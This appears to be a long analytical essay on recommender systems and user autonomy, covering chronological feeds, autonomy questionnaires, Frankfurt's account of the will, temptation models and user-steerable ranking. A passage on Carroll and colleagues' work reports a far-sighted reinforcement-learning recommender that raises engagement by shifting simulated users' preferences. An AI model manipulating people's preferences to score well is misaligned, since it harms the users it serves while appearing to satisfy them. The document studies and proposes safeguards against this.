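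One simulation is more favourable to chronological feeds. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, modelled how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. For each user and account, the model multiplies three estimates:

expected retweets = posts the user sees · share of those from the account · chance of retweeting each one

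To simulate a chronological feed, they changed only the middle of the three estimates, so that users saw only accounts they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often those accounts posted. Attention became more evenly spread in every run, by roughly the equivalent of one extra account per user. The accounts' audiences also overlapped more. Engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user each month, although it rose in about a third of the months.

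The gain in diversity partly results from how Pisani and colleagues built the model. Users in it cannot start retweeting new accounts, so "more diverse" means a more even split among accounts the user already liked. Five accounts from one party would count as more diverse than two from opposing parties. The model also holds posting fixed, along with the relationships that Gauthier and colleagues found an algorithm can change.

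The simulation doesn't contradict the null results on polarization, because audiences can overlap more without anyone feeling warmer towards opponents. A chronological feed would have been a useful sixth ranking in the Challenge, because researchers could have measured both audience overlap and feelings towards opponents in the same people.

### Whether warmth is a sign of agonism

Stray's team cites Sax and Crawford and says its goal is "not to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus" but to make conflict constructive. The team measured this by affective polarization, empathy and support for political violence. Of these, only affective polarization improved, so any claim that the rankings served agonism depends on what affective polarization measures.

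Agonists care whether people accept their opponents as legitimate, which people can do without liking them. A trade unionist might give conservatives 10 degrees on the thermometer and still insist that they take office when they win. Her neighbour might give them 50 and see nothing wrong with keeping their candidate off the ballot. Only the trade unionist treats conservatives as adversaries in Mouffe's sense, but the thermometer makes her look more hostile. The question about friendship has the same weakness, since adversaries don't have to want to be friends. The team acknowledges research that finds little connection between affective polarization and support for undemocratic norms or violence.

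The team's questions about violence, such as when it is acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders, came closest to capturing the difference between an adversary and an enemy, but the answers to them did not improve.

An agonist would find it even harder to count cooler feelings towards one's own party as progress. Mouffe thinks loyalty to democracy comes largely from identifying with a side in it. If she is right, about half of the measured improvement might be a loss. The change could also be healthy, if people became more willing to criticise their own leaders, but thermometer ratings can't show whether that happened or people gave up on politics.

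Sax wanted provocative and marginalised voices to reach readers as long as they didn't turn opponents into enemies. But Challenging Stereotypes excluded strongly partisan posts, and Diverse Approval excluded civic posts that a model predicted one side would dislike. Piccardi and colleagues came closer to Sax's aim by targeting posts with several antidemocratic or hostile features. However, their program flagged a third of political posts, and one of its eight features was opposition to bipartisanship, which an agonist would often regard as ordinary politics.

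A better survey would measure whether people think the other party has a right to campaign and govern, and whether they would accept losing to it. It would also need to check that they still disagreed about policy and still cared about politics. The Challenge did measure political interest, using questions placed in the feeds, and found no significant change, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 1,614 answers.

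The team also has 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote during the experiment, but had not analysed the text when it published the first results. Analysing it could show whether people who were given the new rankings kept arguing with their opponents, and whether they did so with less contempt.

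## Autonomy as a psychological need that can be measured

Thermometer ratings may be a poor measure of agonism, but in 2020 researchers had no way to measure respect for autonomy in recommenders, according to *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020). Engineers can test a recommender against mathematical definitions of fairness or privacy, but codes of AI ethics often list respect for autonomy beside these principles without a way to measure it. Varshney, then at Salesforce Research, proposes training recommenders on a measure of autonomy from psychology.

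The concern behind the proposal comes from medical ethics, where autonomy requires liberty (independence from controlling influences) and agency (the capacity to act intentionally). Varshney thinks recommenders reduce liberty by controlling what people see. They often reduce agency too, because people don't give informed consent when they must accept a service's terms or go without it.

### Self-determination theory and its index

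The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that people thrive when they satisfy three needs: autonomy, the feeling of having choice over what one does; competence, the feeling of being good at it; and relatedness, the feeling of being connected to others. Autonomy has a special place among them because a person can satisfy the other two needs and still lack it. If an employee feels skilled and well liked but works only to avoid her manager's anger, her work would count as controlled under the theory.

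Autonomy in this theory differs from independence. Weinstein, Przybylski and Ryan (2012) explain in *The index of autonomous functioning* that people can willingly depend on others, provided they endorse what they are doing and it fits their values. So a listener who gladly lets a recommender choose her music can be fully autonomous, even though the recommender reduces her liberty in the sense Varshney takes from medical ethics. The proposal therefore measures a different concept of autonomy from the one it starts with.

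The Index of Autonomous Functioning (IAF) has 15 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all true") to 5 ("completely true"). The statements form three subscales of five each.

| Subscale | What it covers | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship/self-congruence | Acting in line with one's values | "My decisions represent my most important values and feelings" |
| Interest-taking | Curiosity about one's own reactions | "I often reflect on why I react the way I do" |
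| Susceptibility to control | Acting under pressure | "I do a lot of things to avoid feeling ashamed" |

The total is

IAF = authorship + interest-taking − susceptibility to control

where each term is the average of its five ratings. It can run from −3 to 9, and the average in the first sample was about 5.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

Weinstein and colleagues began with 198 statements and gave them to 1,432 people recruited online. They first dropped statements that nearly everyone answered the same way, then those that five experts did not all assign to the intended subscale, then those that did not group cleanly with the rest. In a second sample of 1,005 people, a model with three subscales fitted the answers well, while a model with one fitted badly. A Russian version of the index, tested on 689 students, has the same three subscales.

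People with high scores also said their need for autonomy was better met (a correlation of 0.64 among 91 students). In a week-long diary study of 342 adults, high scorers reported more energy and less stress. Most of this evidence relies on correlations between self-reports, and scores on the index correlate at 0.33 with a tendency to present oneself favourably. The links to self-acceptance and helpfulness remained after the researchers corrected for that tendency.

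The control subscale is a poor fit for recommenders. Its five statements are about avoiding shame or feeling bad, pressuring or manipulating oneself, and believing things in order to be liked, not about whether someone or something else is steering the person's choices. The original pool included "I feel pushed around by other people in my life", but this statement is not among the final 15.

### From a person's score to a system's score

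Varshney's first two steps are to survey a recommender's users with the index and average their scores to measure how well the system respects autonomy. Researchers had already used the index this way to assess new technologies for older people.

Comparing average scores between apps can mislead because people choose their apps. Suppose users of one video app average 5.4 and users of another average 4.8. The gap is more than a third of a standard deviation, but it may have existed before anyone installed either app. Extraverts score higher on the index, for example, and so do people who remember their parents as supporting their autonomy. To attribute a difference to the recommender, a platform would have to randomly assign people to different rankings.

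Even then, the index may barely change, because Weinstein and colleagues designed it to measure a stable trait. They gave it to students three times over six months and reported a consistency of 0.86 for the average of the three scores, where 1 means perfect agreement. Their statistics imply a consistency of only about 0.67 between any two single scores. They did not test whether a change in people's surroundings can raise or lower scores.

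Detecting a shift of 0.05 SD would again take more than 6,000 people in each group, or roughly 3,500 if the platform also surveyed everyone beforehand. Large platforms could survey that many people, but it would be a slow way to choose between rankings.

The average score can also rise while the scores of the users who matter most fall. If 90% of users gain 0.1 points and the other 10%, who use the app compulsively, lose 0.8, the average rises by 0.01. Susceptibility to control also has a correlation of 0.52 with depression, so an app that improved people's mood might score better without giving them any more say over what they see.

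### Training on the answers

The last step is to train the recommender with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers had recently used to teach language models to summarise. People compare pairs of summaries, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write summaries that the second model predicts people will prefer. These judgements are about particular summaries, but an IAF score describes a person. Someone who sees 60 recommendations a day sees 5,400 in three months, and a score at the end doesn't show which ones affected it.

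Varshney does not address this difficulty. A platform could avoid it by using the index only to evaluate rankings, for instance by running three of them for six months and keeping the one whose users score highest. This would resemble retention testing more than training on feedback. A company would also need permission to use the index, since the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Index of Autonomous Functioning (IAF)* page allows free use only for academic purposes.

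Training on survey answers is feasible when the question is about a single item. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Once someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of a video, the app may ask, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of people respond, which leaves less than one answer per 10,000 views. Clicks and viewing time would outweigh so few answers, so the engineers gave the answers their own part of the ranking model and trained the main part to match its output. In live tests, measured satisfaction improved.

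The same method could probably work with a question about autonomy, such as whether the viewer had really wanted to watch the video. The Kuaishou team defended its question partly by showing that satisfied viewers also watched and liked more than usual. That check would be wrong for autonomy, because the answers would be most useful where they differed from what viewers did, as when someone watches for an hour and then says she had not meant to.

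### Steering that people don't notice

The most serious problem is that people can only report influences they notice, and better data would not solve it. If a feed gradually leads someone from cooking videos to extreme diets, she may come to see dieting as part of who she is. She can then sincerely agree with "I strongly identify with the things that I do", which may raise her score. A recommender trained on such scores would learn to repeat what it had done to her. It would also learn to avoid a clumsier nudge that she noticed and resented, even if that nudge did her less harm. Harry Frankfurt's account of the will, on which people are free when they act on desires they endorse, faces a similar difficulty if the feed has also shaped what they endorse.

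Varshney mentions a partial remedy from medical ethics but does not build it into the measure. Doctors must respect a patient's choices and tell her what she needs to know to make them. An auditor could check whether a platform tells users what its ranking maximises and lets them refuse that ranking. Varshney leaves open whether anyone can define respect for autonomy mathematically, without tests on human subjects. The audit would not need to survey users either, but it would assess only the platform's conduct and could miss a feed that people find impossible to stop using.

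### Scales made for technology

Psychologists have since written questions about particular technologies, which removes some of the index's faults. In *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (2018), Dorian Peters, Rafael Calvo and Richard Ryan introduced four scales, one each for a product's interface, a task people do with it, the wider behaviour it supports, and life as a whole. A social media app can do well on one scale and badly on another, since its settings may offer plenty of choice while compulsive use leaves people with less control over their time.

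Burnell, Peters and colleagues (2023) revised the scales to score satisfaction and frustration separately in *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction across different spheres*. A TikTok user can now agree that she can customise the app to suit her needs and also that it "makes it harder to find time to pursue what matters to me", without one answer offsetting the other. The team tested the final versions on 1,221 users of Facebook, TikTok and two learning platforms. People whose needs were better satisfied in any of the four areas tended to rate the product as more usable and more satisfying.

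These scales suit Varshney's purpose better than the IAF because their questions are about the product. The TikTok test is also fairly close to a test of a recommender, since one of its tasks was watching videos. But the statements are about the whole app, so answers might reflect its notifications or advertisements instead of its ranking. The survey also covered only one point in time, and people who like an app may credit it with giving them freedom. *Applying and validating the METUX model in Chinese higher education* (2026), which adapts the scales to generative AI, also relies on self-reports.

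People can report how autonomous they feel right after using a system, so researchers don't have to wait months for a change in personality. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) describes an experiment in which people chose actions for a drone while AI support restricted their options, and rated their autonomy four times in one session. Recommender researchers could collect similar ratings after each visit to a feed. *Recommendation-as-Experience* (2026) instead surveyed people on whether the user or a conversational recommender should lead the dialogue when someone is shopping for clothes. Their answers show how much control people want, which can differ from how autonomous they feel.

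### Developing tastes or following intentions

Designers can also build for autonomy without first agreeing on how to score it. In *Recommender Systems for Self-Actualization* (2016), Bart Knijnenburg, Saadhika Sivakumar and Daricia Wilkinson propose recommenders that help people explore, understand and develop their own tastes. Alongside its safest predictions, such a system might show films it predicts the user will dislike, or films for which it can't predict her reaction confidently, so that she can find out whether the predictions are right. This is close to what the index's interest-taking subscale measures, because she learns about her own reactions.

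In *Prediction Accuracy and Autonomy*, Angwald, Areskoug and Said (2022) start from the intentions people already have. They reviewed research in psychology and design and proposed changes to YouTube's recommender. The thesis version, which also analyses 1,883 articles on entertainment recommenders, argues that because people often do things they did not intend to do (a gap between intention and behaviour), a system that learns only from behaviour undermines their autonomy. It proposes giving users more ways to customise YouTube, and collecting data that better reflect their intentions. These proposals are linked, because a setting someone deliberately chose is evidence of what they intend.

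The proposals can require opposite recommendations. If someone sets YouTube to show only programming tutorials, a system that follows her intentions should leave out a documentary about beekeeping. A system for self-actualization might include it because she has never watched one. She may later be glad, but the system overrode her deliberate choice. The conflict is easier to manage if she decides when to explore.

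*SwitchTube* (2026) describes a working app that lets people make this decision. It plays YouTube videos in two modes. Focus turns recommendations off by default and removes autoplay and related videos, while Explore offers them. The designers expected Focus to support users' sense of agency, the feeling of initiating one's own actions, and Explore to weaken it. An earlier survey of 120 US users, *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), gave them reason to expect this. Respondents said that recommendations and autoplay undermined their sense of agency and that search and playlists supported it.

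SwitchTube surveyed people while they were using it, which avoids the index's slowness. However, YouTube does not give outside developers access to personal recommendations, so the app's home page drew on the most popular US videos in each category. Comparing its modes therefore tests how the presentation of recommendations affects autonomy, but not how personalised ranking does. Customising YouTube itself is also difficult. Mozilla found that the site's own controls had only a small effect on later recommendations.

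Work on self-actualization has moved towards explanation. *Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization* (2018) proposed a plan to test the original idea. In *Reading News with a Purpose* (2019), Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues applied the idea to news by explaining to readers the profiles that a recommender had built of them. A reader can learn from her profile, for example, that she has stopped seeing foreign news, and then decide whether she minds. Explaining profiles would also meet part of the duty to disclose, which autonomy questionnaires don't cover.

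None of these designs stops the underlying system from learning from clicks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform changed the content it showed as part of a digital well-being campaign. This forced the recommender to try content it would otherwise have neglected. The evidence suggests that it learned to match users better, which raised engagement and reversed the campaign's intended effect. A recommender for self-actualization could have the same problem, because it also shows unfamiliar items and records how people respond. The experiment did not survey users' well-being, so it can't show whether the extra engagement was unwanted or whether people had found more that they valued.

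## Autonomy as acting on desires one endorses

Someone can spend an evening watching gossip videos without feeling pressured and still wish she didn't want to watch them. A questionnaire about how free she felt could miss this conflict, which is central to Harry Frankfurt's account of the will. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) uses that account to argue that recommender systems make it harder for people to be themselves.

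Frankfurt separates first-order desires, which are for things or actions, from second-order desires, which are about which desires to have or act on. If Maya is in bed with her phone and wants both to watch another clip and to sleep, she has two first-order desires. If she also wants to act on her desire for sleep, she has a second-order desire, and if she keeps watching, she acts against her own will although nobody is forcing her. If she were content to be someone who stays up watching clips, the same behaviour would be fully her own. Frankfurt's standard case of acting against one's own will is an addict who hates his addiction, a "passive bystander to the forces that move him".

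### Brown's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Being oneself requires acting on desires one endorses.
2. Recommenders learn what to show people mainly from behaviour such as clicks and viewing time.
3. Behaviour of this kind can't tell an endorsed desire from a regretted one.
4. Ranking by it therefore pulls people's conduct away from their will.

Brown illustrates endorsement with a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire and would rather be a painter.

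To show how little behaviour reveals, Brown imagines a viewer who skips one video and then stops at another for twelve seconds. The viewer may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may have caught his eye even though he has no preference between the two, would rather see the one he skipped, or thinks both are a waste of time. He may be watching because he hates it, or he may have looked up to talk to his spouse. A system that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish these cases. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point in the 1970s, and Brown applies it to smokers. An observer who sees someone light a cigarette can't tell whether she is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack.

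A longer record would settle some of these cases. A distracted viewer won't keep stopping at the same kind of video, and someone who prefers the other kind may search for it. But a person who watches such videos every night and regrets it every time may leave the same record as an enthusiast.

The conclusion that recommenders pull people away from the desires they endorse also requires that regretted desires leave more traces in the data than endorsed ones. If behaviour were just uninformative about which desires people endorse, recommenders would make mistakes in every direction, such as recommending too many lectures to some people.

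Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, explains why a system trained to predict behaviour might favour people's automatic reactions over their considered judgement. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic reactions (System 1) from slow, deliberate judgement (System 2). Fast reactions are more frequent and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict and the system learns them best. It then shows people more of what triggers them, and their reactions become its next training data. Lerman calls the result functional misalignment because the system does exactly what its engineers trained it to do, and more data of the same kind would not fix it.

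Lerman's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much of the data is reactive. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues supports this picture for political tweets but not for tweets overall. Brown's conclusion is therefore more convincing for some kinds of content than for feeds in general.

*Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) makes the stronger claim that recommenders may keep people from forming second-order desires at all. A feed that always has the next item ready leaves people little time to ask whether they want to want it. This would be harder to detect than the frustration of existing second-order desires, since people who have never asked that question would not feel regret.

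### Evidence from screen-time limits

Brown's main evidence that people use digital media against their own wishes is an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. They let participants set hard-to-override screen-time limits on their smartphones. Participants had no incentive to use the limits, but 78% set binding ones and kept them through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the time they spent on a set of apps including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The economists conclude that people consume more digital media than they would have chosen in advance.

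This is good evidence of conflicting desires, because someone who sets a limit is trying to control what she will want later. It also slightly weakens Brown's third premise, since setting a limit is also behaviour and reveals which desire a person endorses.

The evidence is less informative about ranking. Use fell by 16%, so most of it remained. People may have endorsed the remaining use, or they may have set looser limits than they really wanted. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a recommender, because the apps also have messages and notifications. A time limit also doesn't show which videos someone would rather have seen.

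### When a feed teaches people about themselves

People can't act on the desires they endorse without knowing what those are, so Brown counts self-understanding as a second part of being oneself. Recommenders can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. Brown thinks it was reasonable for her to learn from these suggestions, because she treated them as a reason to ask herself whether she was bisexual and didn't simply accept that she was.

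Recommendations can also mislead users about themselves. In one of Brown's invented cases, a progressive Muslim woman called Farah sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative and sees less of her family to counteract it. But the system may have picked the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what "users like you" means, and in particular whether those users are similar in behaviour or location.

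House's story complicates the argument against behavioural signals. Her viewing pointed to something she had not yet endorsed, and a recommender that followed only her stated wishes might never have suggested the playlist. Brown acknowledges this tension. One suggested remedy is for the system to tell people which groups have tastes similar to theirs, then ask whether they want more of the same.

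### Hidden influence and social conditions

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whom Brown discusses, instead see the threat to autonomy in manipulation, which is hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities for the manipulator's ends. According to a leaked Facebook strategy document they cite, the company could tell when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "a failure". Advertisers could then reach them at those moments.

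Brown treats manipulation as one way of turning people against their own second-order desires, but either can occur without the other. Maya could read her app's published ranking code, understand exactly how it tempts her, and still watch until two in the morning. She would be acting against her will even though nothing was hidden from her. Lerman likewise argues that transparency doesn't protect people from the mechanisms it reveals. Conversely, a shoe company could secretly use someone's loneliness to get her to take up running, which she had wanted to do for years. She would endorse the result, but the company would still have manipulated her. An auditor would therefore need to know what the company knew and concealed to identify manipulation, and what users want on reflection to apply Frankfurt's test.

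Frankfurt's account is procedural, meaning that autonomy depends on how people relate to their desires and not on what the desires are for. *The Power of Algorithms to Redefine Human Autonomy* (Cadelo, 2024) contrasts such accounts with relational autonomy, which feminist philosophers developed. These philosophers object that procedural theorists treat people as if they were separate from everyone else, when people form their desires in relationships, some of which undermine autonomy. On Marina Oshana's version of relational autonomy, a person needs critical reflection to be autonomous, but she also needs social and psychological security, a relevant set of options, and freedom from others who would restrict her decisions.

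A personalised feed can offer too few options for autonomy even if the user endorses every item in it. Cadelo points out that clicks always come from a person's present self, so a system trained on them is unlikely to reflect who she hopes to become. Relational autonomy therefore gives designers a reason, unrelated to elections or public debate, to diversify a feed.

### Endorsed desires that other people imposed

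Relational theorists also have a serious objection to using endorsement as the test. If the lawyer's parents had raised her to wholeheartedly endorse her desire to please them, Frankfurt's test would count the career as her own, even though her parents would have had more influence over her than in the original example. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people have fitted them to restricted circumstances. The political theorist Jon Elster compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

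A girl who grows up among adults who think engineering is for boys may sincerely tell a video app that she doesn't want engineering videos. An app that serves her considered preferences will help keep her away from engineering. If she still watches one such video to the end, that may be a better guide than her answer to what she could come to value.

Recommenders can shape considered preferences too. Cadelo describes three studies by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, in which people saw a recommender's rating of a television episode or a joke and then gave their own. In one study, the researchers had made up the recommender's ratings. In all three, the recommendations significantly influenced what people said they liked. When a platform asks users for their considered opinion, their answers may therefore partly reflect the platform's own influence.

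A relational theorist might recommend showing the girl some engineering videos anyway. But then somebody has to decide that her stated wish isn't really hers, which is the paternalism that defenders of engagement ranking complain about. A milder response is to offer everyone a wider range of videos and let them decline. This doesn't require judging any individual's wishes, though it won't help someone who has learned to decline.

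### Inferring lasting value from return visits

Asking people is still the most direct way to learn what they endorse. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults in the US, concludes that ranking by stated preferences is a promising complement to engagement ranking. But most people don't answer surveys, and *Compass* (2026) notes that people have trouble expressing their preferences accurately. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) instead tries to infer lasting value from whether users come back.

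They assume that each visit makes another visit more likely for two reasons. Content can be moreish, which brings people back soon but wears off quickly, or it can be useful, which has a weaker immediate effect that lasts longer. The rate at which a user returns at time t is

return rate(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′)) ], summed over every earlier visit t′

μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway. α₁ is the average number of further visits that the moreish content in a session directly triggers, and α₂ is the same for useful content. α₁ depends on how well the session's items match a hidden profile of the user's impulses, and α₂ on how well they match a hidden profile of what has lasting value for her. The β terms set how fast the effects fade, and the crucial assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂. In most of the tests, β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1. If the unit of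 time is a day, 2% of the moreish effect remains after a day, compared with 37% of the useful effect.

The program looks for the profiles and fading rates that make the observed visits most likely. It can then rank items by the profile for lasting value alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that only one set of values fits the model, so enough data will reveal it. The proof assumes that the user sees a varied enough range of items and that a session's content doesn't depend on when she visited before. Real feeds often break the second assumption, for example by showing the most important posts since the last visit.

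In simulations, ranking by the estimated profile reached the highest usefulness possible, 0.5 on the model's scale. A ranking that mixed the two profiles, as ranking by engagement might, scored little more than half that as soon as the profiles conflicted slightly. The drop is sudden partly because the simulated items fall into ten tight clusters. When the profiles begin to conflict, the mixed ranking switches from the most useful cluster to one with no particular use, which scores about 0.25. With less tightly clustered items, the loss would probably be more gradual.

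The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle. The test of different fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to make that many visits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from users who behave alike, which would make the method feasible, but people who behave alike can differ in what they endorse.

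People can return to something without endorsing their use of it. Smokers return to cigarettes for decades, and people stay on a platform because their friends are there. The team say they don't model long-term addiction, the case Frankfurt cared about most. They expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement on average. This is consistent with the long Facebook experiment, in which users without quality terms eventually became less active. The method seems better suited to detecting clickbait that people soon tire of than habits they can't break.

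### Temptation and the charge of paternalism

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) consider what the user would otherwise be doing, which return visits don't capture. Recommending worthy items achieves nothing if people don't choose them. One of the three researchers, for example, once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and sent it back unwatched four months later.

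In their model, each item has an enrichment value u, which is what the user truly wants from it, and a temptation value v. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ is the weight she gives to enrichment when choosing. The table shows three videos for someone with a λ of 0.25.

| Video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
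| Popular science show | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Cat video | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

Suppose her alternative is online gambling, with a choice score of 0.5 and no enrichment. If the app recommends only the lecture, she gambles. If it recommends the science show, she watches it and gains 0.6. If it adds the cat video, she watches that instead and gains only 0.1, so an extra option can make her worse off. Now suppose her alternative is studying for an exam, with the same choice score and an enrichment of 0.8. The app should then recommend only the lecture, because she will turn it down and study, but few companies would want a recommender that sends people away.

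Anwar and colleagues compare their approach to libertarian paternalism, the idea that institutions should steer people towards better choices without removing their freedom. But they deny that it is really paternalistic, because any recommender has to serve either the self that reflects or the self that gives in to temptation, and users could decide at the start which system they want. Anwar and colleagues predict that users would always choose their system.

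The prediction depends on people being reflective when they sign up. Someone who installs an app at the end of an exhausting day may want to be tempted. Offering a choice is still a good answer to the charge of paternalism, provided that people can change their minds later. It is a much weaker answer if the platform makes this ranking the default and hides tempting videos based on its own estimates.

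Those estimates are largely untested on people. The algorithm beat four alternatives in simulations with 1,000 users, including when it had to estimate enrichment and temptation from ratings and choices. The team then used real film ratings from the MovieLens website. These don't include the options each user chose from, so the team simulated them. They also assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone, and treated their model's estimates as the truth about each user. These tests show that the method works if the model is right.

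### Penalising changes that the ranking causes

Neither method accounts for where a user's tastes came from. A recommender that makes people easier to please will score better on almost any measure of satisfaction. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating such changes in taste before a platform launches a new ranking, and then training the ranking to avoid them.

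The first step is to train a neural network on the lists users were shown and the choices they made. The network estimates a user's current preferences and predicts her next choice, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. To test a new ranking, the program simulates her choice from a new list, adds it to her history, updates the estimate of her preferences and repeats.

The second step requires a standard for unwanted change. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good changes. They name two reference points they consider fairly safe: the preferences a user started with, and the "natural" preferences she would develop if the recommender picked items at random. The training objective adds up how much the user would value the chosen items by each standard:

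value under current preferences + value under original preferences + value under natural preferences

For example, suppose a feed has given someone a taste for angry political clips. One clip is worth 0.9 under her current preferences, 0.1 under her original preferences and 0.2 under her natural preferences, for a total of 1.2. A gardening video is worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 1.7, so it ranks higher even though she would currently rather watch the clip.

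The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences drift towards what they expect the feed to offer. They compared short-sighted recommenders, which maximise the value of the next choice, with far-sighted ones, which use reinforcement learning to maximise the total value over ten choices. The table shows the average totals when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

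| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement (the first column) by moving users to preferences that were easier to satisfy. What they ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original standards. The penalty largely prevented this. The paper describes engagement as slightly lower with the penalty, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. That is only 8% below the ordinary short-sighted recommender.

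A real platform couldn't observe users' true preferences and would have to rely on the network's estimates. These were correctly higher for the far-sighted recommenders with a penalty than for those without one, but they overestimated the ones without. The estimated sum for the unpenalised far-sighted recommender was 8.91, while the true sum was 6.33. When that recommender had also trained on the network's simulated users, the estimate was 7.17 and the true sum was 3.36. A platform that approved any ranking with an estimate above a fixed score could therefore approve a manipulative one.

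The researchers also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they acknowledge that real platforms may differ. The results show that far-sighted training can produce this behaviour and that a penalty can reduce it, but not how often it happens to real people.

Avoiding changes in what people want is also different from respecting their will. The penalty would make a feed less likely to turn someone into a gambler, but also less likely to give her a love of mathematics that she would be glad to have. It might have kept the lesbian storylines from Ellie House. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless rankings. The random recommender isn't neutral either, because its recommendations depend on what the platform stocks. If most of the videos are celebrity gossip, the method counts a growing taste for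 gossip as natural.

Lerman argues that adding terms to an engagement objective cannot keep users' preferences stable. In Lerman's account, preferences drift because behaviour and ranking keep influencing each other, so the remedy has to limit that feedback loop. The simulation is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since the added terms did keep preferences much closer to where they began. But the terms worked best when the recommender had access to users' true preferences, which no platform has.

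A regulator could limit the loop without such estimates, for instance by requiring that a fixed share of every feed be chosen without using the user's past clicks. Lerman doesn't propose a specific rule and calls the choice of limits a normative decision about whose values these systems should serve.

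## Rankings that users steer themselves

Return visits and estimates of changing tastes are indirect evidence of what users value, but a recommender could also let users say it directly. A request such as "less celebrity gossip, even if I keep clicking on it" expresses a second-order desire that no record of clicks contains. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2025) presents a way to add such requests to an ordinary engagement ranking.

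### From a sentence to a score

The simplest method would be to show a large language model the request and an item and ask how well they match. That takes one query per item, and a large platform may have billions of items. Carroll and colleagues instead use language models to produce training examples for a program that needs much less computation.

One model wrote ten kinds of film request, from "need something short" to "Horror from 1990s BUT NOT zombies". Another rated from 1 to 5 how well randomly chosen films fitted each request. To get finer scores, the team averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If the model gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.4.

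The team then used 220,000 of these scores to train two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. One model, f, converts the request r from user u, and the other, g, converts the description of item i. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results approximates the language model's rating:

v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

Suppose the lists had only two entries, one for humour and one for cruelty. (Real lists are much longer, and their entries don't have such clear meanings.) The request "funny but not mean" might become (1, −0.5). A cruel comedy with the list (0.9, 0.8) scores 0.5, and a gentler one with (0.7, 0.1) scores 0.65, so the gentler film matches the request better.

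The platform can compute every item's list in advance, so a new request needs only one run of an embedding model and some arithmetic. For 10 million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, the team estimates that this is at least 100 million times more efficient than querying a language model about every item.

The match enters the ranking as one more term:

score(u, i, r) = engagement score(u, i) + w · v(u, i, r)

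The match takes little computation, so the platform can use it when first picking candidates from the whole catalogue. The request can therefore bring in items the engagement model would never have shortlisted.

Adding the two scores directly worked less well than ranking the films twice, once by engagement and once by match, and blending the positions. In the user study, the weight on the match ranking, w, was 0.995. If the two weights add up to 1, one place in the match ranking counts as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. Engagement still has some influence because the catalogue has about 87,000 films, so a film 10,000 places higher for engagement can make up for being about 50 places lower for match.

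Carroll and colleagues suggest that the platform could tune the weight w through experiments or let users choose it. If w is low, the added term would hardly change the feed.

### Tests on film recommendations

The first test was a simulation using random pairs of users from MovieLens, the film ratings website. The goal was to make the first user's top ten resemble the second's. A language model played the first user. It compared the current list with the target, wrote a request, looked at the result and tried again, up to three times, and the team kept the best attempt. Filters for genre and decade already closed much of the distance between the lists. Requests cut the remaining distance by about 30% for pairs that started close together and by up to about 45% for pairs further apart. Real users would probably do worse, since they don't have a finished list to aim for.

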